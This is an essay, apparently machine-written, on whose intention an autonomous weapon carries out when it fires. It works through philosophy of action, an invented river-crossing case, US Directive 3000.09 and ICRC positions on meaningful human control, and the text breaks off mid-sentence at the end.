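# Whose intention an autonomous weapon carries out when it fires, and who answers for it

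## From a mission goal to a shot

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Designers set what it will treat as a target, commanders set the mission and its limits, and operators launch it and sometimes supervise it. All of them act with intentions, but none of them has to decide to attack the particular person or vehicle that the weapon hits. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whose intention, if anyone's, the shot then carries out, and about who answers for it when it kills the wrong people.

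### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense has had a written definition of autonomous weapon systems since 2012. Under the current version, from January 2023, such a weapon can, once activated, pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The wording has barely changed in a decade, though Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human" before "operator". According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. It says that sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile, the stored set of readings that marks something as a target.

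International agreement on a definition took longer. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, wrote in its account of the 2023 policy that international forums still had no agreed definition. Outlook India reports that by September 2026 states had agreed on the basic elements of one.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A remotely piloted drone with advanced navigation software isn't autonomous in this sense, because a person picks the target and fires. Software that only recommends targets isn't autonomous either. Israel's military, for example, says that its data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference intelligence, while human analysts identify the targets, officers approve them and commanders decide whether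 to strike. It is fair to ask whether people in that position really decide anything, but that question concerns their conduct rather than the technology.

Weapons that automate only part of an attack are harder to classify. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists the functions that software can take over: finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and steering the munition in its last seconds. A missile that homes in on a target its operator has chosen automates only the last of these. Ukraine's defence ministry described its new interceptor drones in much the same way in June 2026, Outlook India reports, saying that the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command, and the drone does the rest. A weapon is usually autonomous if its software picks out the target after launch, rather than a person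 choosing it beforehand. A Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may have been autonomous in this sense.

People often sort these weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its supervised category, in which an operator can override the weapon. The Pentagon still counts supervised weapons as autonomous. That seems right, because an override only lets the operator stop a shot. If nobody stops it, the weapon fires at a target that no person chose.

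Which weapons count as autonomous is also partly a matter of policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers guided munitions that can select targets independently, but excludes mines. Yet a mine also destroys whatever sets it off, and the person who laid it chose no particular victim, so part of the question of whose intention a weapon carries out predates autonomous software.

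### An invented river crossing

In an invented case, a commander is about to send troops across a river and wants to silence the enemy's air-defence radars while they cross. Staff officers mark out an area of 20 by 20 kilometres and a window of two hours. An operator launches munitions that attack any vehicle in that area matching a radar profile. A year earlier, the munitions' designers set the matching threshold, which is how closely a vehicle's sensor readings must resemble the profile before the software treats the vehicle as a radar. During the two hours, one of the munitions destroys a vehicle that matches. No one picked that vehicle, and quite possibly no one on the commander's side knew it was there.

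Did anyone intend to destroy it? The word "intend" covers several things, and the answer depends on which of them one has in mind.

### Intending something for later and intending it now

Much of the modern philosophy of action descends from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which begins with three uses of the word. A person can express an intention for the future, as when the commander announces "we are going to silence the radars". A person can do something intentionally, as when the operator launches the weapon. And a person can act with a further intention, as when the operator launches it in order to silence the radars. Anscombe's test for intentional action is whether the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that".

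The operator can easily say why they launched the weapon. If asked why they destroyed that vehicle, they would reply that they didn't know about it at all. By Anscombe's test, the operator launched the weapon intentionally but did not intentionally destroy that vehicle, under that description.

The commander is further away still, though distance alone needn't matter. Anscombe discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it and who knows what his workers are doing because he is directing it. She then asks what becomes of this knowledge if they don't carry out his orders. Like this man, a commander who directs people gives orders to others who can form their own intentions about the details, whereas the munition has a threshold that its designers gave it.

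The American philosopher Michael Bratman did the most to explain intentions about the future. His *Two Faces of Intention* distinguishes intending to start the car later today from intending to start it now. The first is more than a strong wish because it is part of a plan. In his theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention controls conduct, tends to survive without constant reconsideration, and serves as a starting point for working out means. Such plans are partial, in that people settle the end early and fill in the details as circumstances change. This lets them coordinate with each other and decide in advance for moments when they won't be able to think.

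Military planning looks like a typical case of setting a goal first and filling in the details later. The commander's plan for the river crossing requires the radars to be silent during the crossing but doesn't specify which vehicle to attack or when. With a crewed aircraft, a pilot would decide those details, but here a comparison of sensor readings determines them.

The standard names for the two kinds of intention come from Alfred Mele, whom *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) quotes at length. A distal intention is an intention to do something later, usually as part of a plan, while a proximal intention is an intention to do something now. The commander's intention to silence the radars is distal. The operator also has a proximal intention at the moment of launch, but it concerns launching.

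Not everyone accepts that proximal intentions are a separate kind of intention. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions*, argues that on one understanding they are superfluous, because intentions for the future can already fill their role. *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, a reply to Mele, makes the narrower claim that other mental states can trigger at least some intentional actions. Even if either is right, the lack of a proximal intention in the river crossing still matters, because this dispute is about how a person's mental states produce that person's own actions. Someone who aims a rifle at a truck has a mental state directed at that truck, whatever the correct theory calls it. No one in the river crossing has a mental state directed at the vehicle that the munition destroys, and that absence needs explaining whether or not the missing state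 is called a proximal intention.

### One act under many descriptions

A quick argument that the operator did destroy the vehicle draws on Donald Davidson. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four true descriptions of one action, which was intentional under some of them but not others. Davidson proposes that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under at least one description.

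The descriptions can run from narrow to broad: the operator pressed a key, launched the munitions, attacked the enemy's air defences, and helped the troops to cross. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, called this the accordion effect, because one can squeeze the description of an act down to a bodily movement or stretch it to include distant consequences. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, gives Feinberg's example: Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who dies of a heart attack, and we can say that Peter killed him. Davidson generalises that an agent causes whatever the agent's actions cause, even if the consequences take time. He writes of a queen who pours poison into a king's ear, "She has done her work; it only remains for the poison to do its."

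By this reasoning, "the operator destroyed the vehicle" is a true description of what the operator did, but it doesn't show what the operator intended. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to order a cup of tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the Bismarck. The officer sank the Bismarck without meaning to. Once a person has made some intentional movement, the accordion stretches over its consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same name for a different idea, that many nested reasons and intentions can explain a single action. Their version is about what people had in mind, so it can't cover a consequence that nobody thought of.

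The accordion also works less well when one person acts through another. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Davidson is sure that Jones didn't shoot Clifford but leaves open whether Jones killed him. The commander in the river crossing acts through staff officers and an operator, who have their own intentions, while the operator acts through a munition. So it is easier to say that the operator destroyed the vehicle than that the commander did, although the purpose of the whole operation comes from the commander's intention.

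An operator who intends to destroy whatever matches a profile has a general intention. As Davidson says of wanting to turn on a light, any of an indefinitely large number of particular acts would satisfy it. Davidson's treatment of Hamlet seems to allow us to say that the operator intentionally destroyed *whatever matched the profile*, and that this vehicle is what matched. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, and that man is Polonius, although Hamlet doesn't intentionally kill Polonius. But Hamlet had noticed that somebody was there before he struck. Davidson's naval officer who torpedoes the Bismarck, believing it to be the Tirpitz, also has a ship in front of him and is wrong about which ship it is. The operator isn't wrong about which vehicle it is, because he or she has no particular vehicle in mind.

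The designers may well have known that their threshold would sometimes match a vehicle that isn't a radar. Anscombe considers a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it will poison the people inside, and says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She defines intentional action by a range of answers and places this one outside it, though she doubts that people can settle what they intend just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more recent view on which the man poisons the household intentionally even though he doesn't intend to. On both views, foreseeing that some vehicles will be wrong matches is different from aiming at one of them.

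### Reasons are not intentions

An intention is a commitment that somebody has. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, and it can be what moved someone or what should have. Davidson analyses the kind that moved someone as a favourable attitude to actions of some sort, together with a belief that this action is of that sort. If we know that James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, we don't yet know his full reason, because he may enjoy pleasing her or think it his duty. Likewise, two operators could launch with the same intention, one out of loyalty to the troops at the river and the other only because of an order. A person can also have a reason for an action but do it for a different reason.

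Reasons of the other kind, unlike intentions, can exist without anyone knowing about them. If an ambulance has stopped beside the radar, that counts against firing even if nobody on the commander's side knows it is there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Bratman's argument that intentions aren't simply extra reasons. Treating them that way makes them too weak, because a decision would be one consideration among many when it is supposed to settle the matter. It also makes them too strong, because a foolish decision could help justify itself. A commander who had no good reason to cross the river doesn't gain one by deciding to cross.

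The difference is important for machines. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who rank reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour, observe that a person who wants to get home usually has no intention about each turn and touch of the brake, and that passengers on a train or in a taxi have none. But a taxi driver does intend each turn. In a driverless taxi, the passenger would still have the same reasons for the journey, but no person would intend to turn left at a particular corner.

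### Who intended what, and when

| Who | When | What they intended | Which vehicle they had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | A year earlier | That the software treat any sufficiently close match as a radar | None, only a class of sensor readings |
| Commander | On ordering the operation | To silence the radars while the troops cross | None in particular |
| Staff officers | While planning | To keep the attacks within 400 square kilometres and two hours | None in particular |
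| Operator | At launch | To launch now, so that the munitions attack matching vehicles | None in particular |
| No person | At the strike | To fire at this vehicle | The vehicle that the munition destroys |

The last row would name a person if someone had chosen or approved the target. A pilot over the area or an operator flying a drone by remote control would have seen a vehicle and decided to fire. An operator approving a recommendation would at least have had one vehicle on a screen to approve or reject. The designers, the commander and the staff could have had the same intentions in all of these cases.

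The claim is that no human intended to fire at this vehicle, which can be true even when everyone involved did exactly what they meant to do and the vehicle really was a radar. It doesn't follow that the munition intended to fire at it instead. Its software compared readings with a threshold, and whether any machine could have intentions is a separate question.

There are four main responses. On one view, the weapon carries out the commander's intention, much as a soldier would. On another, a person must intend each attack. On a third, the question is whether the weapon's behaviour responds to the right human reasons, whoever has them. On a fourth, some shots match no one's intention. All four can accept every row of the table, but they disagree about whether it matters that no person intended to fire at this vehicle (the last row).

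## The view that the weapon carries out the commander's intention

An artillery officer who shells a trench has no particular soldier in mind. A commander who orders a company to stop any tank that comes down a road doesn't know which tanks will come, or whether any will. Few people would deny that both intend the attacks that follow. On one view of autonomous weapons, the same is true of the commander in the river crossing, who intended to silence enemy radars in a certain area for two hours. If the vehicle the munition destroyed was an enemy radar in that area during those hours, it was the sort of thing the commander meant to destroy. The commander's distal intention is then enough, provided that somebody has put the right limits on it, and the attack needs no further intention from anyone.

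### What the Pentagon requires

The US government has come closest to making this view official policy. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require them to exercise that judgment at the moment of firing. A commander who studies the area, chooses the munition and sets the two-hour window has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the commander is asleep when it strikes.

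The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase about "appropriate" judgment is vague on purpose, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security. Human Rights Watch complained that the Department missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity in 2023. The complaint seems fair for this phrase, because no one can tell from such a flexible standard whether a given amount of planning was enough.

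The directive also requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must break off or get more input from an operator. In the river crossing, a munition still searching when the two hours run out has to stop.

The Department also defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or objects that the commander or the operator "did not intend to be the targets" of an American operation. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

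That definition only makes sense if a commander can intend something to be a target by intending to attack things of its kind. If someone had to intend to hit that particular vehicle, every shot at a target nobody knew about would be an unintended engagement, and the Department would have set up an approval process for weapons whose normal uses would count as unintended engagements. On the first reading, destroying an unknown radar is an intended engagement, but destroying a fuel lorry that happens to match the radar profile is an unintended one, even if the munition worked exactly as designed.

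The Department doesn't expect anyone to rule out such mistakes. It lists decoys, jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and it wants the risk of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this doesn't require minimizing the risk by never attacking. A commander who launches the munitions therefore accepts some chance of hitting the wrong thing, just as a commander who orders an artillery barrage does.

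Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets in line with what commanders and operators intend. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases, crewed platforms or drones and target equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The munitions in the river crossing would normally need the review because they go out looking for targets.

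An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 text "a clarification, not a major change" from the 2012 original. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the text within 90 days and a review every year after that, so that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell in early September 2026, so the January 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

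According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April 2026 that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Currently, people initiate the actions. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

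In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Department said that Directive 3000.09 itself keeps a human in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's 2023 text, which sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further intervention by an operator. In the same statement, the Department places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software. This fits the directive much better, and it is all that the commander's-intention view requires, because on that view nobody has to approve each shot.

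### The American argument at the United Nations

American diplomats defended this approach in working papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from 2018, argues that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It also objects to making "control" the standard. An operator might have complete control over a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, so that very little human judgment goes into the strike. Automation can also carry out a judgment that someone made carefully beforehand.

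The obvious example is the guided bomb, which is more automated than an unguided one and usually lands closer to where the crew wanted it to. But it is an easy case, because the crew or its planners chose the target. In a 2019 paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the United States took up the harder case, in which a weapon attacks targets that the commander or operator didn't know about when activating it. It holds that this can be lawful if the people using the weapon can make the judgments that the law of war requires of them beforehand, using the information they have at that point.

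That may well be right as law, but the comparison with a guided bomb isn't enough to show that an autonomous weapon carries out the commander's intention. Better guidance makes a weapon more likely to hit what someone aimed at. When a weapon finds its own targets, though, whether it hits what the commander would have aimed at depends on how well the target description in the weapon matches what the commander had in mind.

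### What a commander can settle beforehand

Before launch, a commander can decide the purpose of the attack, the class of target, the area and the duration. The commander can also apply rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions on when its members may use force. Only some of these decisions and rules reach the munition in a form it can use.

| What the commander settles | In the river crossing | What the munition can use |
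|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect the troops while they cross | Nothing |
| Target class | Air-defence radars | A target profile and a matching threshold |
| Area | 20 by 20 kilometres | Map coordinates |
| Duration | Two hours | A clock |
| Rules of engagement | For instance, no attacks near a hospital | A forbidden zone, if the staff have mapped the hospital |

Air-defence units have long worked with general limits like these. Their commander sets one of three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly.

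If nobody can identify an aircraft, crews must leave it alone under weapons tight but may shoot it down under weapons free. By choosing between the two, a commander decides how crews treat doubtful aircraft without knowing about any aircraft in particular. This is probably the best precedent that defenders of the view have. The commander makes a general decision in advance and answers for it, and may hear about the shots it governs only afterwards.

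A matching threshold has much the same effect as an air-defence commander's choice between weapons tight and weapons free. The munition attacks a doubtful vehicle if the threshold is loose, but not if it is strict. In the river crossing, however, the designers set the threshold a year earlier, without knowing about the crossing. Unless the commander knows roughly where the threshold lies and can change it, or at least refuse to use the munition, the designers have made the decision that an air-defence commander would make.

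### What soldiers understand and munitions don't

Armies use the term "commander's intent" for a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state that the commander wants. It lets subordinates use their initiative to carry out the commander's general intention when their orders no longer fit the situation. In *Mission Command* (2019), the US Army asks commanders to make the statement clear enough for leaders two levels down to understand.

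For example, a commander orders a platoon to occupy a hill so that the enemy can't fire on the crossing from there. When the platoon arrives, the enemy has set up on the next hill. A platoon leader who knows only the order will still occupy the first hill, but one who also knows its purpose will report the change and, if there is no time to wait for an answer, deal with the enemy on the next hill instead.

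Suppose the commander calls off the crossing after thirty minutes. Soldiers sent to destroy the radars would have reason to stop, or at least to ask whether to continue, once they heard. The munitions will keep attacking for another ninety minutes, because the area, the time and the profile still fit. The duty to break off under Directive 3000.09 doesn't obviously help, because the munitions haven't gone outside any limit they can detect. An operator with a working radio link could recall them if the munitions allow it, but not if the enemy is jamming the link.

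Storing the sentence "protect the troops while they cross" in the munition's memory wouldn't be enough. Soldiers can act on that sentence because they know much that it leaves out. They know that the troops no longer need protecting if they aren't crossing, that a radar crew trying to surrender is no longer a proper target, and that their commander would want to hear about a convoy of refugees. They can ask what an order means and refuse an unlawful one. Commander's intent is useful mainly when the plan breaks down, but the munition in the river crossing has only the plan to follow.

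So the munition doesn't carry out the commander's intention as a soldier would. Defenders of the view can concede this, because an artillery shell doesn't understand its purpose either, and the battery commander still intends the barrage. But they then have to rely on the limits placed on the weapon, rather than on a soldier's understanding, to keep it from firing after its purpose has lapsed. A five-minute window leaves less time for the purpose to lapse than a two-hour one.

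### A pilot who relies on other people's judgment

People can easily exaggerate how much soldiers themselves decide. The Dutch legal scholar Merel Ekelhof makes this point in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) by going through the stages of a conventional air strike.

Pilots start with a briefing on what to attack, which weapons to use and what restrictions apply. By then other people have chosen and vetted the target, estimated the likely harm to civilians and selected a suitable munition. The mission follows a standard sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding a target means detecting it, and fixing it means establishing exactly where it is. For a planned strike on a building, analysts have usually done both before take-off, and the pilots bring the coordinates. Tracking matters for a moving target but takes little effort for a building.

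The "target" step is the decision on how to attack, including the choice of weapon and a check that the attack still meets the restrictions. The planners have already done much of this step too. To engage, the pilots fly until the aircraft's computer calculates that the bomb can reach the coordinates, then release it. The bomb then steers itself. The pilots may never see the building, for instance because of cloud. Analysts may assess the damage later from other images.

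A pilot in this position fully intends to hit the building but has hardly any independent reason to think it is a lawful target. Ekelhof concludes that control over the use of force is spread across many people and stages, and that a debate about the person at the trigger overlooks most of that control. This is good evidence that autonomous weapons are not the first to separate the person who judges a target from the person who attacks it.

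The example supports the commander's-intention view less than it may seem to. In the air strike, somebody considered this particular building and decided that it should be destroyed. The pilot relies on that decision, and the pilot's proximal intention is directed at the same building. In the river crossing, nobody considered the vehicle at any stage, so there is no earlier decision about it to rely on. Ekelhof shows that judgment about a target can come long before the attack and from someone other than the attacker, but this leaves open whether a judgment about a *class* of targets is enough.

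### Judgment over a weapon's whole life

Some defenders answer that judgments about classes, areas and software together supply the human judgment behind an attack. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes this argument. Designers exercise judgment when they choose training data and lay out the operator's screen. Both choices can have legal consequences; for example, a system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets. Commanders exercise judgment when they decide whether to deploy the weapon and when they restrict it to an area, a category of target or a period. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and end attacks that go wrong. Public debate usually focuses on operators, yet they may have the least control, because weapons can act too fast for them to respond or monitoring can be so dull that they stop paying attention.

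"Meaningful human control" is the disputed standard that people should stay in control of the use of force and answerable for it. On this account, it doesn't require a single decisive act by one person, and limits that a commander sets during planning can matter more than a last-minute chance to intervene. The article also warns against assuming that control exists where it doesn't, and says that states should specify who exercises judgment and when. That seems essential, because if judgment is spread over hundreds of people, each of them can easily assume that someone else has dealt with the fuel lorry.

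Jonathan Kwik brings the idea closer to a test in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) by dividing control into five elements. They apply to the river crossing roughly as follows. The commander must know what the munitions can and can't do and what else is in the area (awareness), and must choose a suitable munition and settings (weaponeering). The commander can also change the circumstances, for example by shrinking the area or waiting until the roads are empty (context control). The commander must then be able to foresee the likely effects (prediction), and people must answer for the decision to launch (accountability).

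An example with invented numbers shows how these elements depend on each other. If 500 other vehicles pass through the area and the munitions independently mistake one in a thousand for a radar, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. If the commander cuts the area to a quarter of its size and only 125 other vehicles pass through it, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. A commander who doesn't know the error rate, or has no idea how many vehicles to expect, can't even roughly estimate this risk. On Kwik's approach, that is a reason not to launch, which gives the view a much firmer standard than "appropriate levels" of judgment.

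In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes a way to record such judgments. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients write down what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", people would deliberate before an operation and authorise what an autonomous system may do during it. Devitt has in mind operations that move too fast for anyone to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. The directive would also help establish afterwards who had authorised what.

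Advance care directives often fail to fit the illness the patient gets, and a relative or doctor then has to work out what the patient would have wanted. If a munition has no radio link, nobody can make a similar judgement after launch. Patients also decide about their own treatment, whereas commanders decide about other people's lives. The idea that a person can deliberate properly at one time about what should happen at another still applies to both.

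This view assumes that people exercise judgment at each stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

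These are ten projects out of more than 300. Some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, so the survey doesn't show that the Pentagon fields autonomous weapons carelessly. But it suggests that nobody should take judgment in the early stages of a weapon's life cycle for granted. The life-cycle argument depends on that judgment, because there may be none at the end.

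### Whether a general intention covers an unforeseen target

Even with careful planning, a general intention may not extend to a particular target that nobody foresaw. Just Security gives an example in its discussion of the Pentagon's definitions. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunted for single tanks in the area, they would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation. If they attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the strike would bear command responsibility.

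Under the Department of Defense's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, doesn't count as such a group. Defenders of the view therefore can't cite the directive to show that a commander who describes a class has selected its members, and have to argue instead that nobody needs to select them.

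They reply that the problem of the scattered tanks lies in how the order was drafted. If the brigade commander ordered an attack only on that formation, the order may well have lapsed when the formation broke up, and the drones should turn back or request instructions. If the order was to destroy any enemy tank in the valley for the next hour, it covers the scattered tanks. A commander who expects tanks to scatter can decide in advance whether the order should cover them. They therefore see no difficulty in a target that nobody foresaw individually, provided that someone foresaw its kind and decided what to do about it.

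The reply works for the tanks but is less convincing for an enemy radar with an ambulance parked beside it. The radar belongs to the right class and is in the right place at the right time, but the commander would quite possibly have spared it. People's general intentions contain exceptions that they never state and may never have thought about. This usually does no harm when a human subordinate carries out the intention, because the subordinate would make many of the same exceptions. A munition makes only the exceptions that someone has programmed into it, and only when its sensors can detect that they apply.

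Defenders can say that a shell in flight can't make an exception for the ambulance either. The commander's duty is to consider beforehand how likely such cases are and to hold fire if they are too likely. This reply is strong for weapons that act within seconds or in places where little else could match the target profile. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, has a fairly narrow target class because few civilian vehicles emit a signal like an air-defence radar's. The reply is even stronger for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, since hardly anything else flies at a warship the way a missile does.

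The reply gets weaker as the window grows longer, the area busier and the profile looser. When a shell lands, the commander's judgment about the trench is perhaps a minute old. In the river crossing, the judgment may be two hours old, and it was never about the place where the vehicle stood. The commander's intention still explains why munitions were searching those 400 square kilometres. But if one of them hits a fuel lorry, or the radar beside the ambulance, the profile and the threshold mostly explain that strike.

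## The view that a human must intend each attack

On the view that a human must intend each attack, every use of force needs someone who considers the target shortly before the weapon fires and decides whether to fire. If the operator in the river crossing had been watching through the munition's camera when it found the fuel lorry, they might well have seen that it was a lorry and stopped the attack. They might also have spotted the ambulance beside the radar, and would probably have heard if the commander had cancelled the crossing.

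The practical argument for this view is that the facts that make an attack lawful can change faster than anyone can plan for. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives several examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The law protects wounded soldiers from the moment they can no longer defend themselves. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to shoulder it, so the two could look nearly the same to sensors. A requisitioned civilian vehicle is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but usually not before or after. People on the spot also misjudge such cases, especially when they are frightened or angry, but they at least consider the particular case in front of them. A commander who sets a target profile, an area and a time limit has considered only the general kind of case.

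### Where the demand comes from

The best-known wording of this view comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit the harm weapons do. In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a doctrine note the ministry had issued two years earlier described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said that letting the aircraft fire on its own would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

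In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone isn't enough human control. That seems right, since otherwise even a minefield would be under human control. Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Under this standard, the operator and the planners must know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why a specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. In the river crossing, the operator takes a positive action by launching, but has no information about the vehicle.

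Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, developed the idea for diplomats at the UN talks. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. From these they conclude that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, its user must have accurate information, people must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable.

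They also say this control must be at the tactical level, the lowest level of the military hierarchy at which someone must make a legal judgment, so a general's orders for a campaign can't replace a decision about an individual attack. A person must judge the legality of each attack, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

### Why killing might need a judgment about that killing

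The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued early on for the same conclusion. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he defends a ban on grounds of human rights and the law of war. He argues that three legal principles implicitly require human judgment: distinction (attack only fighters and military objects), proportionality (don't cause civilian harm excessive for the military gain) and military necessity. He concludes that individuals and states have a duty, in peace and war, not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force on its own.

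Defenders of the commander's-intention view agree that people have to make the legal judgments, but they say that the commander made them before the launch. To answer them, Asaro needs the further premise that the judgment must be about this particular killing and not just about killings of this sort.

Proportionality offers some support for that premise. As Article 36 points out, no formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to weigh the expected harm against the expected gain. A commander who doesn't know which vehicle a munition will hit, or where, can only weigh typical cases or the worst one. That may be enough when the possible cases are all similar, as at sea, but it is hardly enough when one radar stands in an empty field and another beside a clinic.

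The moral argument for this view comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, quoted in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). Sparrow holds that even in war we must acknowledge our enemies as persons, and that a decision to kill someone must be compatible with doing so. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and Sparrow finds this absence of human intention "profoundly disrespectful". Susanne Burri, another philosopher they discuss, answers that a robot attacking a soldier is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate.

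Burri is probably right about the robot, but Sparrow's complaint is better read as being about the people who sent it. Human Rights Watch objects that these machines would kill without being able to understand the value of a life. A bullet can't understand it either, but people don't object to bullets on that ground, because a person aims them. Artillery is a harder problem for Sparrow, because the crew never decide whether each soldier in a trench should live or die. Either shelling is disrespectful in the same way, or respect requires only that someone decide to fire at the place where the soldiers are. Sparrow's argument also has little force against a weapon that only shoots down missiles.

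### The ICRC's position

The ICRC only partly shares this view, though it is often listed among its supporters. It mainly observes that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target and probably doesn't know what it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Peter Maurer, a former ICRC president, said that the weapon's environment sets it off, not its user.

The ICRC infers that users must judge the lawfulness of every strike that could happen, whatever might trigger it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes that they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC doesn't infer that a person must pick every target. The staff in the river crossing would have to satisfy themselves that anything likely to match the profile in 400 square kilometres over two hours would be a lawful target when the munition struck.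 They couldn't do so with fuel lorries on the roads, though they might in an uninhabited desert. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier is an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. The treaty would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and require human supervision. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC asked for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack. So it accepts that when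 a weapon attacks an object, the connection can be close enough even if nobody intended to hit that particular object.

### The target, the moment and the power to stop

"A human must decide" can mean that someone must intend this target, that someone must intend to attack at this moment, or that someone must be able to stop the attack. Heyns (2017) distinguishes the first two when he describes on-board computers that determine against whom to direct force and when to release it. People often run all three together because a soldier with a rifle satisfies them all, up to the moment of firing. Other weapons don't:

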